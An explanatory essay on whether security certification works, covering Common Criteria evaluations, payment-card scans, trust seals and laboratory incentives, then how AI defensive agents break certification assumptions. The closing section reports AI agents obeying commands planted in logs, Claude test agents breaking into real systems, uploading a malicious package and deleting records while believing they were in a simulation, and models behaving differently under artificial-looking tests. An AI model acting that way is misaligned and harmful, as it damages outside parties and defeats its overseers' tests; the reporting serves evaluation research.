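These percentages are misleadingly low. The software found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13%, and the rest appear to have no vulnerabilities because it had no record to check. Just over half of the 684 had at least one vulnerability. The share is probably lower among certified products in general, since a product is more likely to have a record if somebody has reported a flaw in it.

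About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. Evaluators at the lowest grades could have missed these without being careless, because they mainly look for flaws that are already public. The other 41% were public before certification, so evaluators could have looked them up. But vendors may have patched them in the certified version, and the public documents don't show which patches it includes.

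Certified products have much the same kinds of flaws as other software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The eight most common flaws in a study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products. This comparison covers only the kinds of flaws, not how many there are.

### Higher grades and milder flaws

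Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that had passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Five imaginary products show how it works:

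| Product | Rank by grade (5 is strictest) | Rank by severity of flaws (5 is worst) | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 26. For *n* products without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. This is a weak correlation. Product A has the lowest grade and the worst flaws, but B has the second-lowest grade and the mildest flaws.

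The real correlations with severity were about this strong:

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Keeping track of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

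Stricter evaluation had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities, and for EAL the tiny correlation could easily be due to chance. Products that were evaluated more strictly did have less severe vulnerabilities on average. But strictness accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings for EAL and 12% for vulnerability assessment (the squared correlations), so Janovsky and colleagues overstate this relationship when they call it strong.

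Version tracking, which is largely record-keeping, correlated with milder remaining flaws as strongly as searching for vulnerabilities did. If the searching were what made those flaws milder, its correlation should stand out. Each EAL bundles many requirements whose levels tend to rise together, so we cannot tell from the data which of them helped, if any did.

Products evaluated for how their vendors handle reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities, and slightly more severe ones. A likely explanation is that vendors with good procedures publish more of their flaws, in which case counting CVEs penalises them for being open.

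### Other explanations for the correlations

The study has no control group of uncertified products. A vendor that can afford a strict evaluation may write better software anyway, or may sell a simpler product with less to go wrong. Researchers also examine a widely used operating system far more closely than an obscure encryption device, so the device could have worse flaws and still have fewer reported vulnerabilities.

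The result for the number of vulnerabilities is especially weak. The calculation for EAL covered 2,927 certificates, more than four times as many as the software could match to a product record. The study presumably counted most of them as having no vulnerabilities, which could hide a real relationship. Certificates also aren't always independent. NIAP issued six for Cisco's FTD 7.4 on different hardware, so a study like this one could count a single flaw six times.

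Leaving out smart cards, whose flaws rarely appear in the database, removed most of the products with strict evaluations. A follow-up paper, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), found that smart cards made up 32% of all certificates but 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the products that laboratories attack hardest.

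The software also counted every flaw in a product, whether or not the evaluation covered the part that contained it. One certified network camera, for example, was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. Counting every flaw makes sense for buyers, who run the whole product, but it is not a fair test of the laboratory's work.

### Maintenance updates

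Janovsky and colleagues also examined what happened to certificates after flaws came to light. They read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability had become public between certification and the update. All 25 included some analysis of vulnerabilities, but several were troubling:

- One vendor dealt with a vulnerable feature by changing the user guide to make sure that the feature stayed off. The flaw apparently remained in the product.
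- Another update fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several vendors argued that the flaws were outside the scope of the evaluation. They gave their reasons in a confidential report, so customers could not check them.

Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the confidential analyses and listing every vulnerability considered. They do not say how many of the 25 updates had problems, so the examples show that the process allows such outcomes but not how common they are.

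### The metrics GAO asked for

Public databases also miss the flaws that vendors fix during an evaluation, and these fixes may be the main benefit of evaluation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) reported that nobody had measured how effective NIAP's scheme was. NIAP officials said that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But they had not collected the laboratories' data on flaws and fixes, because nondisclosure agreements with vendors made this difficult.

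Two or three fixes would be a substantial benefit if each one removed a flaw that attackers could exploit, but some may have been much less important. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Vendors could also respond to a flaw by removing the affected function from the evaluation, which does not help customers who use that function.

A vendor may also correct the paperwork without changing the product. In *SoK*, a review of how evaluations fail, Patel (2026) draws on experience as an evaluator to describe security targets that don't match the product. A security target might list twelve combinations of encryption algorithms when the device supports only nine. Correcting the list makes the certificate accurate but doesn't make the device safer, so a useful metric would have to count such changes separately.

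Fifteen of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that they had seen benefits, and six of seven vendors said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. These responses are evidence of satisfaction, and perhaps of better development, but they don't show how many flaws customers avoided.

The expense and delay of certification were easier to document. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. According to figures GAO collected from laboratories, evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 cost at most $350,000 and took at most 25 months. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) gives $250,000 and two years as typical, while a Cisco manager quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) said 10 to 18 months was common. Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed products were not the latest versions.

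*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of organisations from late 2021, in which cost and delay were still among the main barriers to certification. Some respondents also said that certification was not a key factor in purchasing decisions. The researchers recruited partly through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so at least some of these complaints came from people who had dealt with the scheme.

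Experts had no data on the benefits, so they could not settle whether certification was worth the cost. Jackson reports one view that evaluations produce more secure products, though they cannot rule out flaws. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said the evidence so far suggested that the scheme was a waste of time and resources, but that he would be "extremely happy to see evidence to the contrary".

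The Department of Defense had agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect such evidence and said NIAP was preparing a report template that would record every improvement made during an evaluation. But in August 2010 NIAP was still not collecting data on effectiveness, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. NIAP does not appear to have published such figures since. Patel gives no failure rates and refers readers to Janovsky and colleagues for them.

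### Six scanning companies and a flawed shop

Researchers can avoid relying on incomplete records by planting flaws themselves. Businesses that handle card payments must meet the payment card industry's security standard, and most online shops show that they do with a questionnaire and a regular scan by an outside company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordered scans from six companies. A scan could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those to pass.

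After each scan, the researchers made only the repairs the company insisted on, then ordered another scan. They repeated this until the shop was certified.

| Company | Approved by the industry's council? | Flaws detected in first scan, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
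| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None noticed that an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through the login forms. Several did notice that the database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but certified the shop anyway. Price was also a poor guide to quality. Companies 1 and 4 used the same system for their scans but charged $2,995 and $495 a year, respectively.

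The scanning process still removed 22 of the 29 detectable flaws with the best company and four with the worst. The approved companies left fewer flaws than the others, though six companies are too few to show that approval made the difference. To be approved, a company must pass a test on a purpose-built site, but passing evidently did not guarantee good results on an unfamiliar site.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This is consistent with the experiment, but some violations may have appeared after a site last passed a scan.

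These were cheap, automated scans, and a Common Criteria laboratory that spends months on one product would probably do much better. But the method carries over. It measured both what the certifiers missed and how much safer certification made the shop.

### How to measure a certificate's effect

Certified products could be better for two reasons. Evaluation may lead vendors to fix flaws, or vendors with good products may be more likely to apply. A buyer choosing between products benefits either way, but a government that requires evaluation needs to know whether it improves them. A randomised trial could find out:

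1. A certification body recruits vendors that want similar products evaluated, before they start preparing. It draws lots to decide which half begins at once and which half waits.
2. When the first group has its certificates, independent testers attack the products in both groups. They spend the same time and money on each and don't know which are certified.
3. The testers attack each product in its evaluated configuration, or the nearest equivalent, and again as customers normally run it. They count the flaws they can exploit, not CVEs.
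4. The organisers add the planted-flaw test proposed for smart-card chips, using some of the copies that go to the laboratories and the testers.

Every vendor in the trial wanted a certificate, so a difference between the groups would come from the evaluation and the preparation for it, not from which vendors chose to apply. Adding a third group of vendors that never sought a certificate could show how much buyers can learn from one, though differences there might have other causes.

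The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose testers find four exploitable flaws in the average unevaluated product and three in the average evaluated one. If the counts vary only as much as those of random, independent events, the trial would need about 2.8² × (4 + 3) / (4 − 3)², or 55, products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If evaluation removed two flaws instead of one, 12 per group would be enough. Real products probably vary more, which would raise both numbers, so the organisers might have to combine several countries' schemes.

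Vendors in the waiting group would object to losing government sales, so agencies would have to let them sell while they wait. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Rahaman and colleagues had to keep the scanning companies anonymous because some forbid customers to publish test results, and nondisclosure agreements hindered NIAP in the same way. A certification body could solve this for future evaluations by accrediting only laboratories whose contracts let it publish totals of flaws found, fixed and missed, without naming products.

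## What happens when the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator?

The vendor is the laboratory's customer, so a nondisclosure agreement can keep the laboratory's findings secret. Murdoch and colleagues see a clear conflict of interest, because vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Assessors may also be reluctant to criticize a paying client openly, so FedRAMP invited them to share their doubts in private.

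### Why governments stopped doing the work themselves

The Orange Book's evaluators were engineers at the National Security Agency. They worked for the government, which would buy and use the products they examined, so they had no commercial reason to pass a weak one. But their evaluations were so slow that agencies insisting on certified products had to accept old technology.

Commercial laboratories can hire more staff when demand grows, and vendors rather than taxpayers pay for them. Murdoch and colleagues, who criticise the commercial system, accept that there were "good economic reasons" for adopting it. A single government centre would have struggled to evaluate as many products as the Common Criteria laboratories now do.

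Government evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, and it was later accused of subverting the Dual_EC random number generator. A foreign buyer could reasonably prefer a commercial laboratory to the NSA.

### When a certificate separates good products from bad

Akerlof's used-car town, where good cars are worth $2,000 and bad ones $1,000, also shows how a lenient evaluator affects a market. Suppose a garage starts certifying cars, and an owner who has to sell can get $2,000 with a certificate and $1,000 without one. The inspection costs $200. A good car passes without repairs, and its owner gains $800. A bad car needs $1,200 of repairs to pass, so its owner would lose $400 and doesn't apply. Only good cars are certified, so buyers can rely on the certificates.

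Then a second garage opens and passes any car for $200. Owners of bad cars now gain $800 too, as long as buyers trust the certificates. Once every car has a certificate, buyers have to guess which cars are good again, and the good cars start to leave the market as before, but now every owner has also paid $200.

According to Anderson and Fuloria, a certificate signals quality only if a good vendor can get it for less than a bad one, and the difference is large enough that the certificate isn't worth its cost to the bad vendor. Fees and paperwork cost both vendors about the same, so the difference comes mainly from tests that a weak product fails, which force its vendor to repair it or abandon certification. A laboratory that is lenient with its customers weakens those tests.

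### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to show visitors that a site respected their privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware.

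| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have slightly lowered a visitor's trust.

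Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the operators of untrustworthy sites were especially keen to get the seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and it earned a fee for approving a site but nothing for refusing one. Among all TRUSTe's members, popular or not, the untrustworthy share rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

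TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed, that every certified site had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force, because Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges that a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that TRUSTe's standard left out behaviour that most visitors would care about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied the standard. The result persisted when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, so it wasn't simply due to certified sites being more complex.

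The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled, and the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after public comment, bars it from misrepresenting its certification process.

BBBOnLine's seal complicates the argument against vendor payment, because BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail even though they paid it up to $7,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999. Its members did better than average, although three bad sites are too few for a firm conclusion. But the checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when Edelman studied it. It later closed the programme to new applicants. An evaluator can be strict while taking the applicant's money, but it may then lose most of the market to a lenient competitor.

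### "Common Criteria evaluated"

No government body reviewed TRUSTe's decisions, whereas every Common Criteria certificate needs government approval. British banks found a way to use the Common Criteria name without that approval.

Shoppers in Britain pay by putting a card into a PIN entry device and typing their PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both under rules that required a device to meet at least one of four conditions. One condition was that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device. Only the Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile required a device to detect or resist any added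 bug that could capture PINs. Anderson and Fuloria attribute the $25,000 figure to the APACS profile, but Drimer and colleagues attribute it to Visa.

The Cambridge researchers captured card details and PINs from both models using cheap parts and basic technical skills. They repeated the attack on the Ingenico device in a London shop for the BBC, with the shop owner's consent. Both devices protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but card details and PINs crossed a poorly protected connection unencrypted. The banks could have issued cards that encrypted the PIN, but they chose cheaper ones, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts.

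In November 2007 the researchers sent their findings to the companies and authorities involved and asked for the evaluation reports. APACS refused to name the laboratory or release its report. It disputed the researchers' view of the risk, saying tampering was harder than they described and that criminals had simpler methods. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public.

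GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British Common Criteria scheme, contradicted that last claim. It replied that reports on certified products have to be public, but this device had only been evaluated. A licensed laboratory had examined it for APACS, and no government certification body had checked whether the security target was appropriate or the testing adequate. GCHQ would object if someone falsely called a device "Common Criteria certified", but anyone could call one "Common Criteria evaluated".

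GCHQ's distinction matters because the case is not a failure of government review if no government reviewed the device. But few shopkeepers or cardholders could have known the difference, and Murdoch and colleagues found that even vendors claimed certification. The secrecy also protected the laboratory, because APACS would not say which country had licensed it and outsiders could not tell which authority could discipline it.

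Drimer and colleagues doubt that any small, cheap device could have met the requirements. If they are right, an independent evaluator could have failed every device and told the banks that their profile was unrealistic, but a laboratory that wanted more work from the industry had good reason not to.

Cardholders had the most to lose from a bad payment device but no say in choosing it. Banks approved the devices and merchants bought them. When customers disputed a payment, banks often accused them of carelessness or fraud. In such cases a certificate can harm the customer as well as give false comfort, because banks asked courts to treat it as evidence against the customer.

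### Do licences restrain laboratories?

The usual defence of commercial evaluation is that governments supervise it. According to *Licensing of evaluation facilities*, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, checks a laboratory's quality system, its technical skills and its ability to apply the evaluation method. Officials also review the results before they issue a certificate. GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that direct government involvement in each evaluation counters any race to the bottom.

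Governments have their own interests, though. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers work, were insecure and favoured French suppliers. According to Anderson and Fuloria, France responded by writing a protection profile that suited its industry and having a British laboratory evaluate it. Britain could then challenge the proposals only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it let them through.

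Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence by 2012, and they reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business. The lack of revocations is weak evidence by itself, because regulators might be reluctant to punish anyone or might correct problems early enough that they never need to.

The United States has since made the threat more concrete. In 2015, NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-86-2015* (2015) introduced penalty points for FIPS 140 laboratories, because they kept submitting deficient reports. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) extended the idea to Common Criteria laboratories, which must also now complete an evaluation every year instead of every two. The model is the points system for driving licences:

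| Problem with a Common Criteria evaluation report | Points |
|---|---|
| Poor project management, such as an outdated schedule | 1 |
| Missing documents or an incomplete report | 3 |
| A security-related error or an inaccurate description of the product | 5 |

NIST suspends a laboratory's accreditation when the laboratory collects 12 points within two years, a total that three serious errors are enough to reach. At first, points expired at the end of each accreditation period, so a laboratory with 11 points could start again from zero the next day. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-149-2023* (2023) changed this for FIPS 140 laboratories by counting points over a continuous two-year period. The Common Criteria version of the rule was still in force in April 2025, according to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), which refers to "a defined two-year period".

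NIST's bulletins do not name any laboratory that has reached 12 points, but the same accreditation programme has suspended laboratories in another field. It suspended SysTest Labs, which tested voting machines, in October 2008 and restored its accreditation four months later (NIST, *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated*, 2009).

The points system gives laboratories a strong reason to write accurate reports, but much less reason to look hard for flaws. Reviewers assign points for problems they can see in the paperwork. If a laboratory misses a flaw and honestly reports finding nothing, the reviewers have no error to penalise, and the rules set no points for flaws that somebody else finds after certification. According to NIST, a new FIPS 140 laboratory must test a government-supplied sample before it can be accredited. This comes closer to testing skill, but it happens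 when the laboratory is trying to impress its regulator, not while it is working for a vendor.

Suspending a laboratory is also difficult for the regulator, because other laboratories have to take on its work. This has probably become harder for FIPS 140, since NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced in March that the programme was pausing applications from new laboratories.

Laboratories could be kept careful by concern for their reputations, without any regulator, but only if buyers know which laboratory tested a product and whether its past work was reliable. NIAP names the laboratory in its reports, but nobody publishes how many flaws each laboratory has missed. Buyers therefore have little basis for comparing laboratories on quality, although vendors can compare them on price and speed.

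### Other ways to pay

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. 3ie, a development research organisation, describes a trial with 473 of these plants. The 240 control plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

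Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution. The cut in pollution matters more for security, because it suggests that honest evaluation can improve what is being evaluated.

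The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show that assigning auditors would have worked without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are also easier for pollution than for security, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody knows how many flaws a firewall has. A certification body could instead plant flaws in products to see whether laboratories find them, or send a sample of products to a second laboratory. If it rechecked one product in ten at full cost, vendors' fees would rise by about a tenth.

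Insurers could also fund evaluations, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they care about the claims they have to pay, which may not include harm to a vendor's customers or the public. Ties to insurers also don't guarantee good tests. Underwriters' Laboratories, which began by testing fire equipment for insurers, issued one of the lock standards that missed a common way of opening locks.

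Anderson and Fuloria would rather put buyers in charge of evaluation where buyers bear the losses. Their example is industrial control systems, whose owners are knowledgeable and lose heavily from sabotage. Shell had agreed to push for one private company's certification when it bought such equipment. Buyer control would not have helped British cardholders, who were too numerous and too poorly informed to organise their own tests.

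Drimer and colleagues proposed rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, after evaluation, in a product that the public has to rely on: $10,000 per vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay, so it would lose money when a laboratory it oversees was careless. This would supply the penalty for missed flaws that NIST's points system lacks. The rewards would have to be set carefully now that AI models can search for flaws cheaply, because a certification body could run out of money before it could discipline careless laboratories.

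*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers several of these arrangements for auditors of AI companies, along with industry-wide levies, but recommends none because there is so little evidence on which works best. For security products, assigned laboratories with regular rechecks look like the most promising option to test first, since the Gujarat trial at least supports that combination. One country would struggle to do this alone, because member countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates. A vendor that disliked its assigned laboratory could apply in another country and use that country's certificate to sell the product.

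## Which assumptions behind certification does an AI defensive agent break?

Even a laboratory with no financial tie to the vendor could certify an AI agent badly if it used methods designed for firewalls. Those methods rest on five assumptions: the product stays fixed, it has a clear boundary, it gives the same result each time, the test resembles real use, and the product only filters what passes through it. None of these is entirely true of a firewall, but the hypothetical company's agent, which reads alerts, isolates laptops and edits firewall rules, departs much further from them.

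### The product stays fixed

A certificate applies to the configuration that was evaluated. For the company's agent, that configuration would have to include the AI model, its written instructions and the tools it can use. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change any of these without the company installing anything.

Small changes to an agent can have large effects. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults, showing each model 32 logs with planted commands, five times each. GPT-4o carried out the planted command in 52.5% of trials, but never did so after Shah added an instruction to report its findings and not fix anything. Deleting that instruction later to make the agent more useful would bring the problem back. The choice of model also matters, even within one company's range. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never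 carried out a planted command, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of trials.

Firewall patches raise the same difficulty, but they usually change only a small part of the code, so a laboratory can concentrate on that part. A new model can change any of the agent's judgements, and the only practical way to find out which ones is to retest the agent.

In July 2024, a security product update that had nothing to do with AI caused a global outage. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs inside the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, to watch for attacks. The company regularly sends it small data files that describe new attacks. On 19 July, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but television stations went off air, flights were disrupted and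 hospitals cancelled appointments, as The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* recounts.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of the sensor released that February. A new detection feature in that version was defined to use 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every data file, including those used in CrowdStrike's tests, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. The first file to specify a value made the sensor read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had no staged rollout, which could have limited the damage.

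CrowdStrike puts each version of the sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, using the data files current at the time. When the faulty version was certified, it already contained the faulty code, but the file that exposed the fault did not yet exist. The company accurately describes these files as configuration data, not code, but the new file still stopped customers' computers from starting. An agent's instructions are also data, so a scheme that re-examined only changes to code would miss changes to those instructions.

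### The boundary is clear

The IBM 4758 showed that software outside a certified boundary can undo the protection inside it. An agent depends even more on what lies outside its boundary, because all its information about an incident comes from other systems.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 model in a simulated corporate network with 26 types of attack. The model received alerts from a detection system and closed those it judged to be false alarms. In one simulation, the model caught 37% of attacks when paired with one detection system and 67% when paired with another, at the same rate of false alarms. A laboratory that certified only the model would have given both combinations the same certificate.

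An agent can also misinterpret missing information. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents alerts from a recorded network and let them search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to close each alert or pass it to an analyst. One common type of agent wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Part of the difference may arise because harder alerts lead to more failed searches. But a search can also come back empty because the agent looked in the wrong place or because nobody collected the log. If a log feed broke at the hypothetical company, its agent might treat the missing records as evidence that there was no attack.

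The damage an agent can do also depends on its surroundings. The approval rule for servers works only if the company's inventory is right. If payroll runs on an old laptop that the inventory doesn't list as a server, the agent can disconnect it without asking anyone.

Laboratories cannot test a product in every possible environment. If an agent draws on ten other systems, and each may be working or not, there are 1,024 combinations. Firewall certificates deal with this by listing assumptions about the environment. A similar list for an agent would have to cover the quality of the buyer's logs, inventory and alerts, which few buyers could vouch for.

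### The same input gives the same result

If a firewall drops a forbidden packet during a test, the tester can reasonably expect it to drop the same packet tomorrow. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may close an alert on one run and escalate it on the next. Developers can turn the deliberate randomness down to zero. When Canale did so and repeated one test, each of the 169 alerts got the same verdict every time. But Gemini 4 still varied between runs when it used step-by-step reasoning.

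Consistency is also of little use if the agent makes bad decisions, and until recently few tests measured the quality of agents' defensive decisions. CyberSOCEval tests how well models understand malware analysis and threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well they answer questions by searching security logs. Even strong models score well below full marks on ExCyTIn-Bench, and *DiagChain* (2026) notes that results vary with the length of the investigation and the amount of data to search. Newer benchmarks are closer to an analyst's job. SIABench, introduced in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), includes harmless incidents, so an agent can't succeed by calling everything an attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 cases and gives credit only for concrete evidence beyond what the alert contained.

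ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark built by Tsegai and colleagues, has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. They compared five standard ways of organising an agent's work, all with the same model (GPT-4.1) and the same search tools. The best wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The agents also disagreed, with 199 of the attack alerts caught by at least one agent but only 32 by all five. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

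The researchers also built a sixth design, in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute, and closing an alert takes stronger evidence than escalating it. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the share that were attacks. A small open model did nearly as well with it, so the high miss rates of the standard designs don't show that AI can't do the job. However, the researchers developed the design after studying mistakes on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

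Tsegai and colleagues ran each agent once per alert, so their results show how much agents differ from one another, but not how much one agent varies from run to run. Occasional failures can easily go undetected in a small number of tests. Canale's recommended system, which sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, left 25 attacks for Gemini 4 to judge, and it missed none. If the 25 cases were independent, that record would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11% at the 95% confidence level. In three new simulations, the model missed four attacks.

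A laboratory would need 299 runs without a mistake to show with the same confidence that an agent mishandles a particular alert less than 1% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Gemini 4 cost Canale less than a cent per alert and took about six seconds, so 299 runs would cost under $3 and take about half an hour. Long investigations would cost more, and the laboratory would have to repeat the runs for other alerts and after every change of model.

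### The test resembles real use

Test conditions have misled certifiers before. Companies approved to scan online shops had passed a test on a purpose-built site, then missed serious flaws on an unfamiliar one. Tests of defensive products are especially likely to mislead because attackers keep changing their methods. Canale's system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of other types. This was mainly because the conventional rules that fed its AI model missed most of the new attacks, so a product without AI would have had the same weakness.

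Run length is a problem more specific to agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. A laboratory that tested the hypothetical agent on one alert at a time could miss a failure that appears only after hours of work, such as the agent forgetting that it needs approval to isolate a server.

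Models may also behave differently because a test looks artificial. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents respond to an attack in progress. During development, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to isolate computers or block addresses when the evidence lacked realistic details about where it came from. Barnes published no figures for this informal observation, but it suggests that a crude test could make an agent look more restrained than it is.

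Agents can also treat a real network as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. These were test agents, not defensive products, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Their task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret from it. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

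- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
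- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

(A separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, involved a model that had internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution.

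When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. A buyer therefore can't infer from the 30% figure how often they would do the same on a real network.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. The company's agent has no such instructions, so the rates don't apply to it. It could still do harm by misjudging its surroundings. Many companies hire testers to attack their live networks, so a defensive agent will see both drills and real intrusions, which often leave similar evidence. An agent that wrongly decided it was in a drill might ignore an intruder, or shut down a real system because it believed nobody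 was using it.

### The product only filters

A firewall mostly decides what to let through, whereas an agent can log in as an administrator and change things. The agent also bases its actions partly on text that attackers can write. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Older products such as firewalls also process data from attackers, and malformed data can trigger a bug, but a developer can usually find and fix the faulty code. Prompt injection often has no such fix, because the agent has to read and consider the attacker's text to do its job.

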